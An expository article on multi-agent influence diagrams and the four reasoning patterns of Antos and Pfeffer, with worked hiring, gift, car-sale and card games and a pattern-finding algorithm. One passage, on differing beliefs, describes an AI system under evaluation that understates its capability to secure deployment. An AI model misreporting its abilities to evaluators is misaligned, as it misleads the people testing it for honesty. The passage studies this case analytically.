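# Direct effect, manipulation and related path conditions in multi-agent influence diagrams when agents hold different beliefs

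## Multi-agent influence diagrams and the assumption that everyone knows the game

A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) is a graph that represents a game, meaning any situation in which several agents make choices and the result for each depends on the others' choices as well as its own. The nodes stand for chance events, decisions and payoffs, and the arrows show which depend on which. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2003) proposed the diagrams as a compact way to write down large games and a faster way to solve them. An earlier version (Koller and Milch, 2001) has the same title.

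The diagrams can also be used to work out when an agent has any reason to care which option it picks. *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games* (Pfeffer and Gal, 2007) traces such reasons to four kinds of path through the graph: direct effect, manipulation, signaling and revealing-denying. It assumes that all the agents have the same diagram in mind. *Reasoning Patterns in Bayesian Games* (Antos and Pfeffer) later extended the analysis to games whose players may hold different beliefs about what they are playing.

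### Nodes, edges and decision rules

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) explains MAIDs with a small hiring game. A worker is either hard-working or lazy, knows which, and decides whether to go to university. A firm sees whether the worker went to university, but not the worker's temperament, and decides whether to offer a job. The worker gains 5 from an offer. Going to university reduces the worker's payoff by 1 if hard-working and by 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away. In each cell below, the worker's payoff comes first and the firm's second.

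| Worker | Firm offers the job | Firm rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-working, university | 4, 3 | −1, −1 |
| Hard-working, no university | 5, 3 | 0, −1 |
| Lazy, university | 3, −2 | −2, 0 |
| Lazy, no university | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

The MAID for this game has five nodes of three kinds. Temperament (T) is a chance node, a variable that no agent controls. Education (E) and hiring (H) are decision nodes, and each belongs to the agent who makes the choice. The worker's payoff (W) and the firm's payoff (F) are utility nodes, which also belong to agents. An agent may own several utility nodes, and its total payoff is their sum. The graph must be acyclic, which means that following the arrows from a node never leads back to it.

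The meaning of an edge depends on the type of node it enters. An edge into a chance or utility node means that the probabilities or payoff at that node depend on the node at the other end. W has edges from T, E and H because the worker's payoff depends on all three. F has edges only from T and H because the firm does not care about the degree itself. An edge into a decision node, called an information edge, shows what the agent observes before choosing. There are information edges from T to E and from E to H. The diagram represents the firm's ignorance of temperament simply by omitting an edge from T to H. In the older representation, a tree of successive moves, the modeler has to express the same ignorance by grouping branches that the firm cannot tell apart.

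A node's parents are the nodes that point into it. For every chance and utility node, a full MAID specifies a probability distribution for each combination of the parents' values. (A utility node's distribution is trivial, because its parents determine the payoff exactly.) The MAID doesn't specify distributions for decision nodes. Instead, the agent making the decision chooses a decision rule, which gives a probability for each option, for each thing the agent might observe. For example, "go to university if hard-working, otherwise don't" and "toss a coin whatever your temperament" are both decision rules for E.

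The edges between chance nodes only have to represent the probabilities correctly; they need not be causal. Hammond and colleagues develop causal games, in which the edges also have a causal interpretation.

### From decision rules to equilibrium

A decision rule has the same form as the probability table of a chance node. So once every decision has a rule, the decision nodes behave like chance nodes, and what remains is a Bayesian network: an acyclic graph with a probability table at each node, which together fix the probability of every combination of values. If π stands for the full set of decision rules and pa(V) for the values of V's parents, the joint distribution is

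P(all values; π) = ∏ P(v | pa(V)) × ∏ π(d | pa(D)),

where the first product runs over the chance and utility nodes V and the second over the decision nodes D. For the hiring game this comes to

P(t, e, h, w, f; π) = P(t) · π(e | t) · π(h | e) · P(w | t, e, h) · P(f | t, h).

An agent's expected utility is its average payoff under that distribution, summed over the utility nodes U that it owns:

EUᵢ(π) = Σ over U owned by i, Σ over u, of u · P(U = u; π).

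Suppose half of all workers are hard-working and the rest are lazy. The hard-working go to university, the lazy don't, and the firm hires only graduates. Half the time, the firm hires a hard-working graduate, which is worth 4 to the worker and 3 to the firm. Otherwise both get 0. The expected utilities are therefore 2 for the worker and 1.5 for the firm.

An agent's decision rules are a best response if no other rules would give it a higher expected utility while the other agents' rules stay fixed. A set of rules for all agents is a Nash equilibrium if each agent's rules are a best response to the rest. The rules just described are not a Nash equilibrium. The firm's rules are a best response, but the worker's are not, because a lazy worker who went to university would be hired and would get 3 instead of 0.

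If both kinds of worker go to university and the firm still hires only graduates, the result is a Nash equilibrium, because nobody can do better by changing alone. The worker's expected utility is 3.5. The firm expects 0.5 from hiring graduates, against −0.5 from rejecting them. The equilibrium is odd because it depends on how the firm would treat applicants without degrees, and there are none. Nash's condition allows this because it doesn't constrain choices in situations that never arise. In another equilibrium, nobody studies and the firm hires everyone. The firm is exactly as well off as before, and the worker's expected utility rises to 5. A game can have many equilibria, and it has at least one whenever every agent has perfect recall, meaning that at each decision an agent still knows its own earlier choices and whatever it knew when it made them. Koller and Milch showed that a weaker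 condition on memory is enough.

### When a path carries information

Much of what follows depends on two kinds of path. A directed path follows the arrows all the way, like T → E → H → F in the hiring game. An undirected path is any chain of neighboring nodes without repeats, whichever way the arrows point. Influence travels along directed paths, but information can also travel along undirected ones, because an effect is evidence about its cause. Whether the information gets through depends on what the observer already knows, and there are three cases.

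- **Chain.** Poison makes a tree sick, and sickness kills it: poison → sickness → death. News of the poison makes death more likely. But to someone who already knows that the tree is sick, the poison is no further evidence about whether it will die. Observing the middle node blocks the path.
- **Fork.** Temperament affects both whether a person takes a degree and how well that person works: degree ← temperament → quality of work. The degree is evidence about the work until the observer learns the temperament, and then it is evidence of nothing more. Observing the middle node blocks this path as well.
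- **Collider.** Poison and beetles can each make a tree sick: poison → sickness ← beetles. Here the path starts out blocked, and observing the middle node opens it. Say each cause has probability 0.1, they are independent, and the tree sickens if and only if at least one is present. The sickness raises the probability of poison from 0.1 to about 0.53. If an inspection then finds beetles, it falls back to 0.1; if it finds none, poison is certain. Observing something further downstream of the collider, such as a visit from a tree doctor, opens the path too.

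A set of observed nodes d-separates two nodes if it blocks every path between them. The two nodes are then independent given those observations, whatever probabilities the modeler puts in the tables. If some path stays open, the two nodes are dependent for at least one choice of probabilities. They may still be independent under the modeler's actual choice, because two influences can cancel, so the graph alone cannot prove a dependence.

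Colliders matter in games because agents observe one another's choices. The worker's degree, E, depends on the worker's temperament, T, and decision rule. If a modeler adds the rule to the graph as an extra parent of E, then E is a collider between the rule and T. The firm observes E, which opens a path from the worker's rule through T to the firm's payoff. So the firm cannot tell how strongly a degree indicates temperament unless it knows the worker's rule. A degree proves that the worker is hard-working if only hard-working people study, but it is no evidence of temperament if everybody does.

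Koller and Milch turned this construction into a general test for strategic relevance, their term for whether an agent needs to know the rule at one decision to choose well at another. In their example, Alice wants to build a patio with an ocean view, but her neighbor Bob's tree is in the way, and she considers poisoning it. Bob can see whether the tree is sick, though not why, and can pay for a tree doctor. Alice needs to know how Bob will respond to a sick tree before she can decide whether to poison it. Bob doesn't need to know how likely Alice was to use poison, because he sees whether the tree is sick, which blocks the path.

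MAIDs were designed to let an analyst use strategic relevance to split a large game into smaller ones and solve them in sequence, which can greatly reduce computation. They can also be much smaller than game trees. Koller and Milch describe landowners along a new road, each of whom decides what to build after seeing only the plots just to the north. The MAID grows in proportion to the number of owners, while the game tree grows exponentially. But when different early moves lead to quite different later decisions, a naive MAID can be exponentially larger than the tree. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) gives a procedure that avoids this by converting any game tree into a MAID of at most the same size.

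### One diagram for everybody

All of this reasoning uses a single diagram. The firm and the worker reason from the same share of hard workers, the same payoffs and the same arrows, and each relies on the other to do so. A standard MAID is assumed to be common knowledge, meaning that every agent knows it, knows that every other agent knows it, and so on. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) makes this assumption explicit in order to remove it.

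Agents may disagree about at least three things: probabilities, payoffs and which edges exist. If everyone has a degree and the firm thinks half of all workers are hard-working, it hires. If it thinks a fifth are, it expects −1 from hiring and −0.2 from rejecting, so it rejects everyone. A worker who attributes the wrong one of these estimates to the firm will mispredict its decision. A disagreement about payoffs arises if a worker thinks the firm loses nothing by hiring lazy workers. For edges, a worker might believe that the firm has a private reference from an old teacher, which would add an information edge from T to H to the worker's diagram but not to the firm's.

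Foxabbott and colleagues give an example with two of these disagreements at once. A human is deciding whether to deploy an AI system whose capability is high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise. The system reports its capability, truthfully or not, and gets 1 if deployed and −1 if not. The human can see the capability directly and is testing for honesty. Deploying an honest system is worth 1 to the human, deploying a dishonest one −5, and not deploying 0. The system wrongly believes that the human sees only the report and wants to avoid high capability, with a payoff of 1 for deploying a weak system and −5 for deploying a strong one.

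In the game as the system sees it, always reporting "low" is part of an equilibrium, because a human who learned nothing from the report would still expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 from deploying, and so would deploy. In the real game, the human sees a capable system understate its ability and refuses to deploy it. The resulting pair of policies is not an equilibrium of either diagram, so an analyst who solved only one of them would not have predicted it.

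### Types and the common prior

Game theorists could model uncertainty about the game long before MAIDs, using an approach from John Harsanyi's papers of 1967 and 1968. Each player has a type, which encodes the player's private information about payoffs and beliefs about the other players. Manea's *Bayesian Games* defines a Bayesian game as consisting of the players, their actions, some unknown payoff parameters θ, a set of types for each player, the payoff functions, and, for each type tᵢ of player i, a belief pᵢ(θ, t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) about the parameters and the other players' types. Because the other players' types also include beliefs, a single type determines what a player believes, what the player believes others believe, and so on. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, every type of every player maximizes its expected payoff given its beliefs.

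Most work then also assumes a common prior, which is a single distribution q over parameters and types that yields every belief by conditioning: pᵢ(θ, t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) = q(θ, t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) for every player and every type. Players can still hold different beliefs, but only because they have observed different things. This assumption is convenient because it turns uncertainty about the game into uncertainty inside a larger game that everybody knows, in which chance draws the types from q and each player observes its own. But it rules out some ordinary situations, such as two people with no private information who give the same event probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2. Each person has only one type, so conditioning on it changes nothing, and q would have to give the event both probabilities.

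Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists accept that tastes are personal but assume that everyone shares the same prior probabilities. Economists rely on Leonard Savage's theory of expected utility, which derives both utilities and probabilities separately for each decision maker. Robert Aumann defended the common prior assumption by arguing that rational people with the same information should hold the same beliefs, so any difference in probabilities must come from a difference in information.

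Morris's main argument against that view uses one of Aumann's own theorems. If two people share a prior, and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities are equal. People with a common prior could therefore never disagree openly, yet apparently rational people often do. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman replies that the theorem also requires other assumptions, such as common knowledge of which prior they share, and constructs cases in which people who lack that knowledge disagree openly. This reply considerably weakens Morris's argument, but it doesn't answer his question about Savage or give a modeler a positive reason to impose a common prior on agents who may be wrong about the game, like the AI system in the evaluation example.

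A more practical worry is that a model without a common prior could accommodate any behavior. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* argues, following Morris, that this worry is mistaken. Computational difficulty is a stronger objection. Antos and Pfeffer hold that a faithful model of a real system sometimes has to do without the common prior, but they also point out that equilibria, already hard to compute in Bayesian games, become harder to compute without it. That difficulty is part of their case for studying reasoning patterns instead.

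## The four patterns when all agents share one view of the game

A reasoning pattern is a condition on the paths in a MAID. An analyst can therefore check for a pattern without computing an equilibrium, and often without knowing the probabilities and payoffs.

### When a decision matters to the agent making it

Antos and Pfeffer (2008), in *Identifying reasoning patterns in games*, presented an algorithm that finds the patterns by examining the graph, so they had to state each condition precisely enough for a computer to check. They start from the idea of a motivated decision. Let q be one combination of the things an agent might observe before deciding. Antos and Pfeffer call the decision motivated if, for some q and some pair of options d₁ and d₂,

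EU(d₁ | q) ≠ EU(d₂ | q),

where EU(d | q) is the agent's expected utility from choosing d after observing q, while the other agents keep to their decision rules. A single q is enough. A night guard's choice between raising the alarm and staying put is motivated even if it matters only on the nights when there is a noise.

Whether a decision is motivated depends on what the other agents do. Suppose Ann wants Bob's help and can give him a tool without losing anything herself. Her choice matters if Bob's rule is to help only when he has the tool, but not if his rule is to refuse in any case, although the diagram is the same.

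*On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games* therefore considers only well-distinguishing strategies, in which an agent treats two observations differently only if the difference matters to its own payoff. Under that restriction, every motivated decision belongs to at least one of the four patterns. Conversely, if a decision belongs to a pattern, some choice of probabilities and payoffs would make it motivated, but those in the actual game may not.

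### The kinds of path

A path is decision-free if no decision node lies strictly between its two ends. Only chance events can then lie between them, so no agent can interrupt or redirect the influence.

Every decision on an effective path, except possibly one at the start, must itself belong to at least one reasoning pattern. An agent passes on an influence only by choosing differently in response to it, and an agent with no stake in the choice has no reason to do so. This definition is circular because patterns consist partly of effective paths, and a path is effective only if the decisions on it have patterns. The algorithm handles this by first treating every decision as effective. It then removes that status from decisions with no pattern and rechecks the rest until nothing changes.

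Two further kinds of path need not follow the arrows. A back-door path from a node is an undirected effective path whose first edge points into that node. The simplest case is D ← C → B, where C is something Ann knows when she makes decision D, and B is Bob's payoff. Changing D would not change B in this diagram, but if Bob sees Ann's choice, he may learn something about C, and so about what his own options are worth.

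A front-door path starts with an edge that points out of the node. Antos and Pfeffer call such a path indirect if it contains a collider, like R in D → R ← C → B. Again, D has no influence on B. But if Bob sees R, he can learn about C, and how much he learns may depend on D.

An undirected path conveys information only if it is open, meaning that the observed nodes do not block it. In the table below, D is a decision by Ann, and N is a later decision by Bob. A is Ann's payoff, B is Bob's, and C is a variable that Ann's decision responds to.

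| Pattern | Paths that must exist |
|---|---|
| Direct effect | D to A: directed and decision-free |
| Manipulation | D to N: directed and decision-free<br>N to A: directed and effective<br>D to B: directed and effective, avoiding N |
| Signaling | D to N and N to A, as for manipulation<br>D back through C to B: a back-door path, open given what Bob observes apart from D and its consequences<br>C to A: effective, avoiding D, and open given what else Ann observes that is not a consequence of C |
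| Revealing-denying | D to N and N to A, as for manipulation<br>D to B: a front-door indirect path, open given everything Bob observes |

Manipulation, signaling and revealing-denying share two requirements. Information about Ann's decision has to reach Bob before he chooses, and his choice has to affect her payoff. The patterns differ in why he would respond. In manipulation, Ann's decision changes what his options are worth. In signaling, it is evidence of something she knows, and in revealing-denying, it changes what he can find out.

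### Direct effect and manipulation in the gift game

Now suppose that giving Bob the tool lowers Ann's payoff by 1. Bob sees whether she has given it to him, then helps her or refuses. His help raises her payoff by 5. Bob gets 1 if he helps with the tool, −2 if he helps without it, and 0 if he refuses. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Ann | Bob helps | Bob refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the tool | 4, 1 | −1, 0 |
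| Keeps the tool | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

Bob helps if and only if he has the tool. Ann therefore gives it to him, because she gets 4 from giving it and 0 from keeping it.

The MAID has two decision nodes, the gift (G) and the help (H), and two payoff nodes, A and B. Bob sees the gift, so there is an edge G → H. Each payoff depends on both decisions, which adds the edges G → A, H → A, G → B and H → B.

The edge G → A is a directed decision-free path from Ann's decision to her own payoff, so G has direct effect. Antos and Pfeffer explain in *Using Reasoning Patterns to Help Humans Solve Complex Games* that "directly" means only that no other player's decision comes between the action and its result. The result may still be uncertain, and other things may affect it. In the gift game, the direct effect of giving is the loss of 1, which on its own would be a reason to keep the tool.

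Bob's decision also has direct effect, through H → B. It cannot have any other pattern because nobody chooses after him, and the same is true of the last decision in any game.

Ann's reason to give the tool is manipulation, which needs three paths:

- G → H lets Bob respond to the gift. If he could not tell whether he had the tool, his choice could not depend on it.
- H → A gives Ann an interest in his response.
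- G → B gives Bob a reason to respond, because the tool changes what helping is worth to him, from −2 to 1.

The path from G to B must avoid H. The graph also contains the path G → H → B, but such a path exists whenever Bob sees what Ann did and his own choice affects his utility. If it counted, almost any visible action would qualify as manipulation, including one that didn't change the utility of any of Bob's options.

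If we remove G → H, Bob has to choose without knowing whether Ann gave him the tool. Ann then saves 1 by keeping it, whatever he does. Bob can work this out, so he refuses to help, and both of them get 0. Ann would still give up 1 for his help, but she can't get it with a gift he doesn't see.

Without H → A, Bob still helps if he has the tool, but his help is worth nothing to Ann. She would get −1 by giving him the tool and 0 by keeping it, so she keeps it.

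Removing G → B makes the tool useless to Bob, so his choice no longer depends on it. He refuses if helping always costs him 2 and helps if it always brings him 1. Ann should keep the tool in both cases, for a payoff of 0 in the first and 5 in the second.

Even when helping always brings Bob 1, he could adopt the rule of helping only if Ann gives him the tool. Ann's best response would be to give it, and Bob would then help and get his 1, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Refusing to help would lower his payoff by 1, but he never has to carry out that threat. The restriction to well-distinguishing strategies excludes the threat, because the gift doesn't affect what Bob's options are worth to him. Antos and Pfeffer consider the restriction reasonable for computational agents but say it is unclear whether people ignore observations that don't affect their payoffs. If Bob resents people who give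 him nothing, a modeler can include the resentment in his payoff, which restores G → B.

Manipulation also depends on the edge H → B, although it is not part of any of the three paths. Suppose the tool is worth 1 to Bob whether or not he helps, and helping costs him nothing. Then G → H, H → A and G → B remain, but Bob no longer has a reason to prefer helping or refusing, so his decision belongs to no pattern. The algorithm removes Bob's decision, and Ann's manipulation pattern no longer holds.

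Manipulation can fail because of the payoffs even when the graph has every required edge. Suppose Ann gives Bob 2 in cash instead of the tool, and helping still lowers his payoff by 2. He gets 0 if he helps and 2 if he refuses, so he refuses. The gift affects his payoff, as the graph requires, but it raises the value of both options equally. To persuade him, Ann has to change the difference between them. The edge G → B is the same for both gifts, so only the payoff table distinguishes them.

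Longer paths show why some parts of the definition allow intervening decisions and others don't. Suppose the tool belongs to a neighbor, Carol. Ann offers Carol money to lend it to Bob, and Bob sees only whether he has received it. Every path from Ann's offer to Bob's decision goes through Carol's decision, so none is decision-free. In the technical sense, Ann is therefore manipulating Carol, not Bob. Carol sees the offer, which changes what lending is worth to her, and her decision affects Ann's payoff through Bob's decision. That path is effective because Bob's own payoff depends on whether he helps. If it didn't, lending him the tool would give him no reason to help, and Ann would have no reason to pay for it.

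*Using Reasoning Patterns to Simplify Games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2008) gives a shorter definition of manipulation, in which an agent cannot influence its own utility directly and has to influence it through another agent. This definition would exclude the original gift game, because Ann influences her utility directly by paying 1 for the tool. The path conditions contain no such restriction, so her decision has both direct effect and manipulation. If the tool cost her nothing, G → A would disappear and manipulation would be her only reason to care which option she chose.

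### Signaling in the car game

Ann now has a car to sell. It is sound with probability 0.6. Ann knows whether it is sound, but Bob doesn't. He gains 2 by buying a sound car, loses 4 by buying a bad one, and gets 0 if he doesn't buy. A sale is worth 5 to Ann. Before Bob decides, she can stage a demonstration, which costs her 1 if the car is sound and 6 if it isn't.

If Bob thinks the car is sound with probability p, buying is worth

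2p − 4(1 − p) = 6p − 4

to him, so he buys only if p is above 2/3. With nothing but the initial 0.6 to go on, he expects −0.4 and walks away.

The owner of a bad car never demonstrates it, because a demonstration costs 6 and gains the owner at most 5, by turning no sale into a sale. Bob knows these costs, so if he sees a demonstration he can conclude that the car is sound, and he buys it for a gain of 2.

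If Bob sees no demonstration, he puts the probability that the car is sound at no more than 0.6. Bad cars are never demonstrated, so demonstrating any sound cars lowers the proportion of sound cars among the rest. He therefore doesn't buy. If Ann's car is sound, she gets 5 − 1 = 4 with a demonstration and 0 without one, so she demonstrates it. Before she learns the car's condition, her expected payoff is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, and Bob's is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

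Nash's condition also permits an equilibrium in which nobody demonstrates and Bob never buys. Bob would refuse even after a demonstration, but since there are no demonstrations, this doesn't lower his payoff. If one did take place, refusing would be foolish, because only the owner of a sound car could gain from staging it.

The MAID has a chance node for the car's condition (C), decision nodes for the demonstration (D) and the purchase (P), and the payoffs A and B. Ann sees the condition and Bob sees the demonstration, so there are information edges C → D and D → P. Ann's payoff depends on all of C, D and P, and Bob's on C and P. The signaling paths are these:

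- D → P lets Bob respond to the demonstration.
- P → A gives Ann an interest in whether he buys.
- D ← C → B is the back-door path. Ann's choice depends on the car's condition and so does Bob's payoff, which makes the demonstration worth his attention. Bob observes nothing else that would block the path.
- C → A gives Ann a reason to treat the two kinds of car differently, because the demonstration costs more for a bad one.

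Ann is not manipulating Bob, because the demonstration does not change the car and every directed path from D to B passes through Bob's own decision. He would lose 4 by buying a bad car with or without a demonstration. The demonstration changes only how likely he thinks that loss is. Ann's decision has direct effect because she pays for the demonstration.

If Bob could not see the demonstration, D → P would be missing. He would never buy, so Ann would not pay for the demonstration. If Ann gained nothing from a sale, P → A would be missing, and the demonstration would again only cost her money.

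The back-door path can fail in two ways. If Bob wanted the car only for display and didn't care whether it ran, the edge C → B would be missing, and he would learn nothing he needed to know from the demonstration. Or he might already know the car's condition, perhaps because he used to service it. That adds an edge C → P, and observing C blocks the path D ← C → B. Bob then buys a sound car without a demonstration, and its owner gets 5 instead of 4.

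Signaling also needs a path from C to Ann's own payoff, though the reason is less obvious. Suppose the demonstration costs 1 whatever the car's condition, which removes C → A. Ann wants Bob to buy in either case, so if demonstrations always persuaded him, she would always stage one, since 5 − 1 = 4 is better than 0. A demonstration would then tell Bob nothing about the car, and his estimate would stay at 0.6. He would expect −0.4 from buying, so he would stop buying.

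This argument depends on the restriction to well-distinguishing strategies. Without it, a partly informative equilibrium exists even at equal costs. Suppose Ann always demonstrates a sound car and demonstrates a bad one three times in four, while Bob buys after one demonstration in five and never without one. The probability that a demonstrated car is sound is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75) = 2/3, so Bob is indifferent about buying it. Ann's expected payoff from demonstrating is 0.2 × 5 − 1 = 0, the same as from not demonstrating, so she is indifferent too, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. A well-distinguishing strategy rules this equilibrium out because Ann treats sound and bad cars differently when the difference doesn't matter to her.

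In an example from Antos and Pfeffer, sending a message costs nothing. One player sees a card, which is high, medium or low, and tells a second player what it is, truthfully or not. The second player wins $10 by guessing the card correctly. The first gets $10, $5 or $2 if the guess is high, medium or low, whatever the card is. (The full game has a third player, who also sees the card.) The back-door path is present because the message may depend on the card and the card affects the guesser's payoff. But the sender always wants a guess of "high", so Antos and Pfeffer conclude that the sender has no reason to tell the truth and the guesser has no reason to listen.

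The printed pseudocode for their signaling procedure starts the back-door path at C, the variable behind the signal. Taken literally, this requires an arrow into C, which would exclude the car game and every other game in which C has no parents. An implementation has to start the path at the sender's decision instead, so that D ← C → B qualifies.

The printed version also omits the requirement that the path from C to the sender's payoff avoid the sender's decision. Without it, C → D → P → A would satisfy the condition, and such a path exists whenever Ann observes C, Bob observes D and his choice affects her payoff. Even the sender in the card game would then pass the test.

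The right paths do not guarantee that a signal will separate good from bad. Education has all of them in the hiring game, but if the firm hired only graduates, lazy workers would study too, because an offer is worth more to them than the degree costs. The demonstration separates the two kinds of car because it would cost the owner of a bad car 6, which is more than the sale is worth. Antos and Pfeffer acknowledge this limitation, and add that in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, rational players have no reason to signal anything useful even if the graph contains the pattern.

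### Revealing-denying when Ann doesn't know the condition

Suppose instead that Ann has just inherited the car and knows no more about it than Bob does. She can't stage a demonstration. She can only allow or refuse an inspection, which costs nothing and shows Bob the car's true condition.

If she refuses, Bob expects −0.4 from buying, so he doesn't buy and Ann gets 0. If she allows the inspection, he buys whenever the car is sound, which happens with probability 0.6. Ann then expects 0.6 × 5 = 3 and Bob expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so she allows it.

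In the MAID, L is Ann's decision whether to let Bob inspect the car, and R is what he learns: "sound", "bad" or nothing. R depends on L and on the car's condition, C, so it has edges from both. Bob sees R before he decides whether to buy the car, P. His payoff depends on C and P, and Ann's depends only on P.

The path L → R → P carries the consequences of Ann's decision to Bob without passing through any other decision, and P → A gives her an interest in what he does. The remaining path, L → R ← C → B, is a front-door path because it starts with an arrow out of L. It has a collider at R, and Bob's observation of R opens the path. Ann's permission determines whether Bob can learn anything about C from R, although it doesn't affect the car and isn't evidence about it on its own.

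This is why the path must be indirect. If a directed path ran from L to B without passing through P, Ann's decision would change what buying was worth to Bob, as it would if she had the car repaired, and the pattern would be manipulation.

Here too the pseudocode needs a correction: its test of the path has to include everything Bob observes. As written, the test leaves out any observations that are consequences of Ann's decision. R is one of these, so the collider would stay closed. The same would happen in every game, because the first collider on a front-door path and everything below it are always downstream of the decision where the path starts, so the procedure could never find revealing-denying.

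Without R → P, Bob never sees the result, so he doesn't buy and the inspection is pointless. Without P → A, what Bob does doesn't affect Ann. Without C → R, the inspection reveals nothing about the car. Without C → B, the report is accurate but Bob has no use for it. If Bob already knows the car's condition, his knowledge blocks the path at C, so Ann's permission adds nothing.

With the same graph, Ann can have a reason to refuse the inspection. If the car is sound with probability 0.8, Bob expects 6 × 0.8 − 4 = 0.8 from buying without an inspection, so he buys and Ann gets 5. With an inspection, he buys only if the car is sound, and she expects 0.8 × 5 = 4. She therefore refuses, although the inspection would double Bob's expected gain from 0.8 to 1.6. More generally, if the car is sound with probability p, Ann expects 5p from allowing the inspection. If she refuses, she gets 0 when p is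 below 2/3 and 5 when it is above. She therefore prefers to allow the inspection only when Bob would not buy without it.

Antos and Pfeffer distinguish revealing-denying from signaling by what the first player knows: a signaler knows the hidden variable, and a revealer or denier doesn't. The path conditions allow one decision to have both patterns. If Ann knows the car's condition, the graph has an extra edge C → L, but the front-door path through R remains, so her decision still has revealing-denying. It also has signaling, because her choice may depend on the condition, which gives the back-door path L ← C → B, and she has a stake in the condition through C → R → P → A, since a good report leads to a sale. If owners of sound cars allow inspections, Bob then has reason to suspect anyone who refuses.

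The same person can also make both decisions, in which case the pattern describes gathering information. If Bob himself chooses whether to have the car inspected, his first decision determines what he will know when he makes his second. Inspecting is worth 1.2 to him when the car is sound with probability 0.6, because he would otherwise get 0.

Antos and Pfeffer found a subtler case of this in a game with two rounds of employment. In each round, a principal offers a price for a task, and an agent then works hard or slacks. The agent's type is either good or bad, and the principal can't see which. Good agents get more out of working hard and bad ones out of slacking, though price affects both. If the first offer is very generous, hard work may be the best choice for both types, so the principal learns little. A moderate offer risks a poor result in the first round, but the agent's effort then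 reveals more about its type, which helps the principal set the second price.

This game has no separate inspection. The agent's first-round effort serves as R because it depends on both the price and the agent's type. The path runs from the first price to the first effort, back to the agent's type, then to the second effort and finally to the principal's payoff. It passes through two of the agent's decisions, and it is effective because both affect the agent's own payoff.

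## Why four patterns suffice, how a program finds them, and whether they help people

The four patterns cover every reason an agent can have to care about a decision, as long as all agents use well-distinguishing strategies, meaning they don't react to things that make no difference to them. The claim fails without this restriction.

### A decision that matters without a pattern

In the two-player card game from earlier, Ann is the sender, Bob is the guesser and all three cards are equally likely. Ann still gets $10, $5 or $2 when Bob guesses high, medium or low, whatever the card is.

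Suppose Ann always says "high" and Bob always guesses whatever she says. Her message gives him no information, so every guess has a one-in-three chance of winning and he can't do better than copying her. Ann is also getting the most she can, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Her decision is motivated because saying "low" would bring her $2 instead of $10.

Yet her decision fits none of the four patterns. Only Bob's guess affects her payoff, so there is no direct effect. Her message doesn't change what any guess is worth to him, which rules out manipulation. It isn't signaling, because her payoff doesn't depend on the card, and it isn't revealing-denying, because the message doesn't affect what else he can find out. Her choice matters only because Bob responds differently to "high" and "low" even though the difference doesn't affect his winnings. If he played a well-distinguishing strategy, he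 would respond to all three messages the same way, and Ann would have no reason to prefer one.

Pfeffer and Gal showed that at least one Nash equilibrium always remains under the restriction. It may be worse than an excluded one, as Antos and Pfeffer point out with a similar card game. If Bob ignores Ann and guesses at random, she expects (10 + 5 + 2)/3, or about $5.67, instead of $10. Bob's chance of winning is one in three either way, so the excluded equilibrium was better for her and no worse for him.

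### Why there are four

*On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games* proves that, under the restriction, every motivated decision has a pattern, and every decision with a pattern is motivated for some choice of probabilities and payoffs. The first result is the surprising one. The sketch below explains why it holds but omits the details of which observations block which paths.

Suppose Ann's decision D is motivated. Once every agent has a decision rule, the diagram is an ordinary Bayesian network, and a change in D can affect only variables downstream of it. So at least one directed path must run from D to Ann's payoff. If such a path contains no other decision, D has direct effect.

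If every such path contains another decision, Ann's influence has to go through somebody's choice. Let N be the first decision that responds to hers, and let Bob be the agent who makes it. Bob chooses differently depending on what Ann did. Since his strategy is well-distinguishing, what he observes must make a difference to what his options are worth. Some path must therefore connect D to Bob's payoff without relying on his own choice, and it can take only three forms:

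- The first arrow points into D. Ann's choice is then evidence about something upstream, which under the restriction must matter to her own payoff too, and the pattern is signaling.
- The first arrow points out of D and the rest follow in the same direction. Ann's choice changes what Bob's options are worth, which is manipulation.
- The first arrow points out of D but the path later turns around. Two arrows must meet where it turns, so the path contains a collider, and the pattern is revealing-denying.

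A path from D starts with an edge either into D or out of D, and a path that starts outward either reverses direction later or doesn't, so there is no fifth pattern.

The paths may run through other decisions. Under the restriction, a decision passes the influence on only if it is motivated, so each of these decisions has its own pattern. Antos and Pfeffer later claimed the same completeness for Bayesian games.

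The second half needs only one suitable set of numbers for each graph. The modeler can choose tables that pass the influence along the required paths and keep everything else constant. The gift game, the car game and the inspection already supply such numbers for the smallest graphs.

A pattern guarantees only that some choice of probabilities and payoffs gives the agent a reason to care about the decision, and even a real reason may not be worth acting on. Suppose that giving Bob the tool in the gift game lowers Ann's payoff by 6 instead of 1. Bob still helps if and only if he has the tool, so manipulation still works. But Ann now gets 5 − 6 = −1 from giving it and 0 from keeping it, so she keeps it. The absence of a pattern is much more informative, because if a decision has none of the four, no choice of probabilities and payoffs could give the agent a reason to care about it while everyone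 plays well-distinguishing strategies.

### The algorithm

Antos and Pfeffer use that fact to shrink games before solving them. The input to their 2008 algorithm is a MAID, but the tests use only the graph and the assignment of decisions and payoffs to agents. The output is a simpler MAID. The procedure is as follows:

1. Mark every decision as effective.
2. Test each decision for direct effect, then manipulation, signaling and revealing-denying, stopping at the first pattern found.
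3. If a decision has no pattern, delete the edges into it and replace it with a chance node that gives every option the same probability. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a full pass removes nothing.
4. Delete any information edge that the agent has no use for. An edge from X into a decision is useless if X is d-separated from the agent's payoffs, given the decision and everything else the agent observes.
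5. If anything has changed since step 2, go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

The program can safely begin by treating every decision as effective. By the argument above, each motivated decision has a pattern whose paths run only through other motivated decisions, so no motivated decision can be the first to lose its pattern.

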